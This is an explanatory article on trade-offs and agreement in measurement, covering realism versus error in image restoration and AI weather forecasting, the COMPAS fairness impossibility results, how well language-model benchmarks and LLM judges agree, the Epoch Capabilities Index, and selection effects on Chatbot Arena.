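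Making restorations look real can add much less error. Suppose the damaged image contains a clue to the pixel's value that is right 90% of the time. The lowest-error guess is 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the clue, with an error of 0.36. Copying the clue has an error of 0.4 and looks perfectly real, because +1 and −1 are still equally common. If Δ simply counts wrong pixels, copying the clue is best on both criteria. Blau and Michaeli show that a small change in the data can end this agreement. If a pixel were very occasionally 0, the most likely value might never be 0, and the restorations would then contain no zeros, unlike real images.

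Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using an automatic metric for realism and six measures of distortion. No program had both the lowest distortion and the best realism, and among those that came closest, the programs with less distortion scored lower on realism. The most realistic program had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate one. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) reviews the case where the image must also be compressed, which adds file size as a third criterion.

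### Blurred weather forecasts

A weather model that minimises squared error has the same reason to blur as a program that guesses 0 for the pixel. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show this with a short calculation. Suppose a weather pattern has a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast with standard deviation σ has a correlation of ρ with it. Then

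- expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2ρσ

This error is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the forecast with the lowest error shows the pattern at half its real strength and has an error of 0.75, while a full-strength forecast has an error of 1. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, so they are blurred the most. Meteorologists call the cause the *double penalty*, because a forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized both there and where the storm actually is.

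GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, has grid points about 28 km apart, but its five-day forecasts lose a quarter of the variance in patterns with a wavelength of about 1,250 km. Subich and colleagues retrained it with a loss that separates errors in the strength of a pattern from errors in its timing and position. The smallest wavelength it represented realistically fell to about 160 km, below which it now produced too much detail instead of too little. It located tropical cyclones as accurately as before and no longer made them weaker than in its training data.

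The error of the average of nine forecasts hardly changed, which is consistent with the formula because averaging smooths the forecasts again. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), a model trained with another such loss had more realistic fine detail, but the version trained on squared error generally still had slightly lower error at individual points.

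Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, proved a similar result for forecasts of any single quantity. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts with the lowest possible squared error plus the average uncertainty that remains. So whenever some uncertainty remains, these forecasts vary less than the outcomes and can't have the same distribution. But across nine real datasets, accepting up to 5% more squared error brought the distribution of forecasts closer to that of the outcomes by a median of 17.3%. Similarly, for the uninformed pixel, guessing 0.22 or −0.22 at random instead of 0 raises the squared error by 5% and brings every guess 22% closer to a real value.

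### Record heat, cold and wind

Blurring should matter most for extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across 2020, at most lead times, all three main AI models had a lower average error than HRES for wind, and all but Pangu-Weather did for temperature. The researchers then looked only at cases where the weather at one place and time broke the local 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, which gave 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. In these cases, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time.

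Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data. But an average of possible outcomes is rarely extreme, so even a perfect forecast of the average would underestimate records. Scoring only the days when records occurred also favours models that forecast records often, because their false alarms on other days don't count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and HRES also led in their tests that counted false alarms.

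Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined the misses and false alarms more closely, using forecasts for 2022. These are the figures for record heat:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
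| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally ranked first when the score covered only record-breaking outcomes. Aurora generally came first, and HRES came last at longer lead times, under a version of squared error that covers every day but scores only the part of each forecast or outcome beyond the old record. This second metric is no more neutral than the first, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size and suits models trained on squared error. When the researchers measured the information in the forecasts separately from their calibration, all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records. HRES's lead on the first metric therefore seems to come mostly from forecasting extremes more often, which is better for a user who can tolerate false alarms but not misses.

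### What ensembles change

An *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same time and place, can provide both accuracy and realism because it has more than one output. For the uninformed pixel, a large ensemble of random draws has an average near 0, with an error of about 1, while every member looks real. Each member still has an error of 2, so a user who wants a single forecast must choose between accuracy and realism.

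Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how Google DeepMind trained the ensemble model now called WeatherNext 2. Training minimises the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which for an ensemble is

- CRPS = average distance from a member to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two members

The score is the average distance of the guesses from the outcome minus half their distance from each other, and lower is better. Two guesses of 0 for the pixel are each 1 away from the outcome and 0 away from each other, so they score 1 − 0 = 1. Two random draws are on average 1 away from the outcome and 1 away from each other, so they score 1 − ½ = 0.5. The realistic draws therefore do better than the blur on this score, although the blur does better on squared error.

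CRPS is computed separately at each location, so it does not directly reward forecasts that are consistent between neighbouring places. WeatherNext 2 encourages this consistency by using the same few random numbers for the whole globe. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that models trained on CRPS still tend to produce forecasts with too little fine detail, and adds a term to the loss to correct this.

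With ensembles, AI models can lead on both average error and extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. The table gives the improvement over that ensemble three days ahead:

| Ensemble | All temperatures (CRPS) | Record heat (Brier score) |
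|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 14% |

Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9% to 16%. Much of the gap therefore came from errors that are easy to correct.

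*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based ensemble. On a version of CRPS that covers only values beyond the old record, all four were better two days ahead, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Three were also better for wind, by 16% to 19%, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases where no record occurred, so it was better mainly at avoiding false alarms. When records did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble.

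These rankings also depend on what counts as the true temperature, because global temperature maps are estimates. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 record-heat cases in one standard dataset and 622,799 in another, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one on record heat three days ahead when scored against the second dataset. They did better than it when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 leading by 10%. The AI lead on record heat therefore looks real, but it may be smaller than the 24% in the table.

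### Equal error rates and equal meaning

Remaining uncertainty also makes some definitions of fairness incompatible. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. One of its main findings was that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been rated high-risk than white defendants who did not. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these two standards generally conflict.

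For any group of people, let

- p = the base rate, the share who reoffend
- PPV = the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend
- FNR = the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not rate high-risk
- FPR = the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it does rate high-risk

The tool correctly rates p × (1 − FNR) of the group high-risk. For each of these people, it wrongly rates (1 − PPV)/PPV others high-risk. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly rated high-risk, and dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

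- FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups (equal positive predictive value, or PPV), and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each (equal false negative rate, or FNR). But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B, at 20% compared with 5%. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its PPV the same would mean missing 80% of its reoffenders. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its FNR the same would reduce its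 PPV to 0.5. The tool can equalise all three quantities only if the groups have the same rate of reoffending or it makes no false positives.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities. If the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. If reoffenders score a on average and everyone else scores b, then p = pa + (1 − p)b, so b = (1 − a) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same a and b only if prediction is perfect, with a = 1 and b = 0.

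The proofs don't establish which standard should be relaxed, or that the gap in false positive rates must stay this large. If a better tool had a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. There would be fewer errors in both groups, and the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

### Necessary and observed trade-offs

A trade-off between two existing models is much weaker evidence than a proof. Suppose two programs restore the uninformed pixel. One has a squared error of 1.8, and the inspector spots its output 80% of the time. The other has an error of 1.6, and the inspector spots its output 90% of the time. Of these two, the more accurate program is less realistic. But a third program that draws at random half the time and guesses 0 otherwise beats both on both criteria, with an error of 1.5 and a detection rate of 75%.

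The conflict is unavoidable only on the *frontier*, the set of best achievable combinations. Blau and Michaeli found that among methods far from it, distortion and realism can improve together. In one of their experiments, a network trained for both criteria had the same distortion as a standard method that picks the most likely image, but its output looked far more realistic. Better information can also move the frontier. With the 90% clue, a perfectly realistic pixel has an error of 0.4, less than half the minimum without the clue.

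A new model can end an observed trade-off. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) describes FitzRoy, an AI rainfall model that forecasts accurately and produces fine detail about as realistic as that of physics-based systems, or more realistic at some scales. Similarly, a language model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too, but this alone does not show that every model must.

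Some AI weather models had the lowest average error but were less accurate than other models on record-breaking weather. Part of this trade-off is unavoidable, because a single forecast that minimises squared error has to understate uncertain extremes, however good the model is. But a set of AI forecasts can lead on both everyday temperatures and record heat, and by 2026 some did.

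## How far rankings on different benchmarks agree

When no proof settles whether two criteria conflict, researchers have to test many models on both to find out how well the rankings agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for 17 language-model benchmarks and found a median rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.73. If scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with that correlation rank about 77% of pairs of models in the same order.

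The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a benchmark made little difference. Perhaps some models are better than others at nearly everything, or perhaps the categories are a poor guide to what the benchmarks measure.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with exams and questionnaires, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check whether a test measures it. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed comparing tests with one another. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept. It has *discriminant validity* if they agree less with the results of tests of different concepts.

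Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. Suppose a school tests vocabulary and arithmetic, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers. If the two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.7 and the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.3, the tests probably measure vocabulary and arithmetic. If the correlations were reversed, the multiple-choice tests would mostly measure skill at multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske's full design tests every concept with every method, which separates the effect of the concept from the effect of the method.

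Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted these ideas to language models. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They labelled each benchmark with one concept, based mainly on its creators' description. Four of the concepts were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven were about safety, such as bias and refusal.

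The researchers left out eight benchmarks because their rankings were unreliable. On four of them, the best model scored hardly better than the median one. On the other four, scores depended more on the format of a model's answers than on its knowledge. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, call for a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions have two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. 47 of the models answered all 52 incorrectly. The main analysis covers the remaining 48 benchmarks.

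### Capability tests agree and safety tests often do not

Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", ranked the models in similar orders, but those with different labels often agreed just as well, except for those on summarisation. A model's rank on one reasoning test therefore predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test.

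Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text), many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability for each model across both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly improve the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

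| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both capability, same label | 0.012 |
| Both safety, same label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating abilities as separate helped less when a knowledge test was paired with a reasoning test than when two reasoning tests were paired. By this measure, knowledge and reasoning are not distinct in these benchmarks.

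The largest gain was for refusal paired with over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should decline. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that may look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, and a model should answer them. A model that declined every request would rank first on refusal and last on over-refusal. The models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. Part of the gain of 0.062 comes from this reversal, because the one-ability method assumes that a more able model does better on both tests. The disagreement is a good sign for the benchmarks, since researchers created over-refusal tests to detect a fault that refusal tests miss.

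Disagreement between two tests of the same concept is harder to interpret, because one of the tests may be bad or the concept may have several parts that don't correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs. The score can still be useful even if the signs don't correlate with one another. "Bias" may be a similar collection of problems. The researchers therefore don't treat low correlations among safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction, and they ask developers to state more precisely what each benchmark should measure.

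The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. But all the tests were in languages written with Latin characters, mostly English, and consisted of single questions that a program could score. The results may not apply to long tasks in which a model works as an agent.

### Format and misleading labels

Some of the agreement came from how the benchmarks were built. Desai and colleagues found that, across the bias benchmarks, tests with the same design agreed more than tests about the same group of people. For example, the benchmarks BBQ and DecodingTrust both have separate questions about gender and race. If these tests measured gender bias and racial bias, the two gender tests should agree more closely than BBQ's gender and race tests.

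The researchers then examined reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free responses that must match a stored answer exactly, and free responses graded by another language model. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Sharing a format predicted agreement better than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

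The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models grade all but one of the refusal benchmarks in this group and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Dividing the benchmarks by grader is therefore almost the same as dividing refusal from capability, which would produce a large coefficient even if the grader had no effect. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from a collection called SG-Bench, is better evidence that format matters. It ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

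Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. A typical BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy's average correlation was 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, and a company could improve it by making the model better at reasoning, without reducing bias.

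In DecodingTrust's fairness test, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts that include race and gender, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. Models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this one, possibly because they knew more about real inequalities in income. In contrast, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench agreed far more with other over-refusal tests than with any kind of capability test, so it seems to measure what it is meant to.

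### The general ability factor

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't remove the effect of general ability. If large, recent models beat small, old ones at both knowledge and reasoning, scores on the two kinds of test will be highly correlated even if the tests measure different skills. The researchers suggest estimating general ability first, subtracting the scores it predicts from the actual scores on each benchmark, and comparing what remains.

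The idea of general ability comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom Spearman's rho is named. In 1904, he observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, affected performance on all of them.

One common way to look for such a factor is *principal component analysis*. The researcher rescales the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then looks for the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component weights them all equally, and

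- share of the total variance in the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between every pair, the first principal component accounts for 75% of the variance, and each of the other 16 accounts for less than 2%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for about 6%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in real benchmark scores. To test whether the other components were real, Epoch compared their sizes with those of components from random data. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, but worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

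Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) identified three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Ilić found only one in the same year. The blog considers such results unreliable, partly because the tests don't cover enough of the relevant abilities. Both results could also be correct, since three correlated factors may themselves have a common factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also described models' results with a small number of components. It found that families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into the abilities these components represent.

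A general factor summarises how scores vary within a particular group of test-takers. It doesn't show that models contain a single mechanism for intelligence. A developer with more computing power, more data and better methods will usually improve a model's mathematics and reading comprehension together, which would produce a correlation even if the two skills had nothing else in common. A factor found in one group also may not fit another. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can represent both groups.

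Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A company can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Suppose a company releases a larger model and announces that its score on an ethics test rose from 60% to 75%. If almost every larger model improves by that much, the result is little evidence that the company's safety work had any effect.

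Desai and colleagues found the same problem with some benchmarks but not others. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests given the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. One test of unsafe behaviour, WMDP, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help people build weapons or attack computers, and a model that knows more science will probably answer more of them correctly. But across all the benchmarks, most correlations between capability and safety were weak or negative. Safetywashing is therefore a risk with particular benchmarks, but a high score on a safety test does not generally reflect capability alone.

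A safety problem can be important even if scores on its test correlate strongly with capability. Better understanding of moral questions may improve a model's behavior, and knowledge of how to make a weapon may make it more dangerous. The test can't separate these changes from general progress.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch used the agreement among benchmarks to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *item response theory*, which testing companies use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

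- expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points.

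Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the first and model C took only the second, and each scored 50%. Model B took both and scored 80% on the first and 20% on the second. By the formula, B is 13.9 points above the difficulty of the first benchmark and 13.9 below that of the second. The second benchmark is therefore 27.7 points harder, and C is 27.7 points more capable than A, although they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" benchmarks together. It allows comparisons between models released years apart, when the older benchmarks are too easy for the newer model and the newer benchmarks are too hard for the older one.

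The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes contain little information. For example, models with capabilities of 164 and 166 should score 98.0% and 98.7% on ARC-AGI, whose difficulty is 145.4, but about 45% and 55% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165.

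Epoch sets an arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. It estimates all the values together, so a model's value can change when Epoch adds results for other models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very good in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's value by preparing it for particular benchmarks.

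In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra first on the general index:

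| Index, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra, which led overall, also set a record in mathematics, with a score of 170, but it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

A gap of two or three points could be noise, since the 90% intervals of recent leaders in Epoch AI's table of models extend about three points either side. But the reversal fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have done better on software engineering than expected from their general index, and that earlier ones did clearly worse on mathematics. The same contrast appeared in the second component of the benchmark scores. Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering is therefore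 more likely to be real, although the three-point estimate of its size is uncertain.

These figures should be read with their dates in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol had a general index of 162 in the September comparison but has 161.1 in the table of models. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee in tests on Epoch's own work, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

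### Why agreement weakens among the leaders

The general factor is strongest when the models are very different. Epoch's table ranges from an early StableLM model, with an index of 54, to Claude Fable 5, with 162.5. Almost any test would put those two in the same order. But someone choosing a model usually compares only the best few, and the top four models released by the end of July 2026 were within 1.5 points of each other.

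Statisticians call the effect of studying such a narrow group *range restriction*. It is one reason why pretraining loss is a better guide to ability across very different models than among similar ones. Suppose that across all models, ability has a standard deviation of 1 and a benchmark score has a correlation of r with it. With the score also rescaled to a standard deviation of 1,

- score = r × ability + other influences

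where the other influences have a variance of 1 − r². Now take a group of models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only u. The variance of their scores is r²u² from ability plus 1 − r² from everything else. The covariance between ability and score is ru². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation within the group:

- r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.9 and the spread of ability falls to 30% of its original size, r′ is 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.0729), or about 0.53.

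Two benchmarks agree with each other even less than each agrees with ability, because different additional factors affect each one's scores. If both have a correlation of 0.9 with ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.9², or 0.81, across all models. In the narrow group, where each has a correlation of 0.53 with ability, it is 0.53², or 0.28. With normally distributed scores, the two benchmarks put 80% of pairs in the same order across all models but only 59% in the narrow group. Two benchmarks with an overall correlation of 0.81 can therefore disagree about which of two leading models is better about two times in five.

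The formula assumes that score depends linearly on ability and that the other influences are equally large at every level of ability. Neither assumption is exactly true of real benchmarks. For instance, when the best models all score close to 100%, a benchmark separates them even less well than the formula predicts.

Epoch AI notes the same problem in its own correlations, which are higher for benchmarks whose results cover many years because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The median correlation of 0.73 therefore doesn't apply to a comparison between this month's best models. The wide range of models may also have made the knowledge and reasoning tests in the study by Desai and colleagues look more alike than they would among leading models only.

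A weak correlation among leaders doesn't show that the benchmarks measure different things either, because the "other influences" in the formula include noise from the choice of questions as well as real specialised skills, such as Claude's in software engineering. Telling noise from skill requires error bars on the scores or a pattern that holds across several benchmarks or generations of models.

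### Judges that rank well on one test and badly on another

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge to score answers that a simple program can't check. Researchers choose these judges by testing them, and different tests can rank them differently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of labelled examples. On MT-Bench, a judge should pick whichever of two answers human experts preferred. On JudgeBench, it should pick the objectively correct answer. RewardBench contains pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better.

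The researchers ranked the judges by *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a judge agrees with a fraction p of the labels and would agree with a fraction c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
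| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 12 places higher. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three tests. Spearman's rho, calculated from the full list of ranks, is 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, and 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench.

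Some of the movement in rank is noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were close together. All 21 were between 0.38 and 0.51, so the average gap between adjacent judges was about 0.007. With 2,391 comparisons and chance agreement of about a third, the standard error of each kappa is around 0.015, so a judge could easily move several places by luck. The values on JudgeBench were more spread out, from 0.27 to 0.88.

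But noise can't explain Llama's fall. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.60 for the median judge, a gap about six times its standard error. Norman and colleagues' other explanation is that the tests measure different things. A judge may share people's taste in answers without being able to tell whether a proof is correct. The researchers turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, to keep the comparison even, so these ranks may not hold for judges that reason first.

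The ranking also depends on the metric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on MT-Bench by simple agreement (85.1%, excluding comparisons that people called a tie) but fourth by kappa. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led by simple agreement and Claude Opus 4.6 led by kappa.

The sharpest contrast was between consistency and accuracy. Norman and colleagues asked 17 of the judges to repeat their verdicts several times. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it ranked 19th on JudgeBench. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, favouring one position about 69% of the time even though every pair of answers appeared in both orders.

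## How preparing for a test, or selecting on it, changes the ranking

The model that comes first on one benchmark tends to have a smaller lead on the next, even if nobody prepared it for the first. Winning usually takes ability, but also strengths that happen to suit the test and some luck with the questions.

### Selection alone

Suppose that every model's score on a test is

- score = 60 + ability + test-specific part

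A model's ability is the same on every test. The test-specific part of its score includes luck and narrow skills, such as a knack for multiple choice, and is unrelated to the test-specific part on any other test. Across models, ability and the test-specific part each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and each contributes half the variance in scores.

If model A beats model B by 10 points, some of that lead comes from ability and some from the test-specific part. Both vary equally, so on average each accounts for 5 points. On a second test, A keeps its advantage in ability, but its test-specific advantage is zero on average, so the expected lead is 5 points. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When scores on both tests have the same spread, the expected lead on the second is the lead on the first times the correlation between them, which here is 0.5. If the correlation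 is 0.28, as in the earlier example of closely matched leaders, a 10-point lead on the first test gives an expected lead of 2.8 points on the second.

The drop is larger for a model that someone picked because it came first among many. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected results are:

| Models compared | Winner's score on the first test | Same model's score on the second test |
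|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.6 | 62.8 |
| 10 | 75.4 | 67.7 |
| 100 | 85.1 | 72.5 |

The winner loses half its advantage over the average model each time, but that advantage is larger when more models compete. The best of 100 models is still a good choice, since it should score 12.5 points above average on the second test, although on average about 17 of the other 99 will beat it there.

A longer test reduces the luck in the test-specific part but does not remove the narrow skills, so some regression remains however many questions the test has.

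### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also use selection to raise their scores. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

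Even if all 27 versions had been identical, the highest score would probably have been too high, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single submission would, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 versions. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

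LMArena's operators dispute the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They object that the simulation drew scores from a distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. Their own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. They also say that their policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could submit several.

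A rough calculation supports the operators' position on luck. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high on average. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is much larger than the standard error, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

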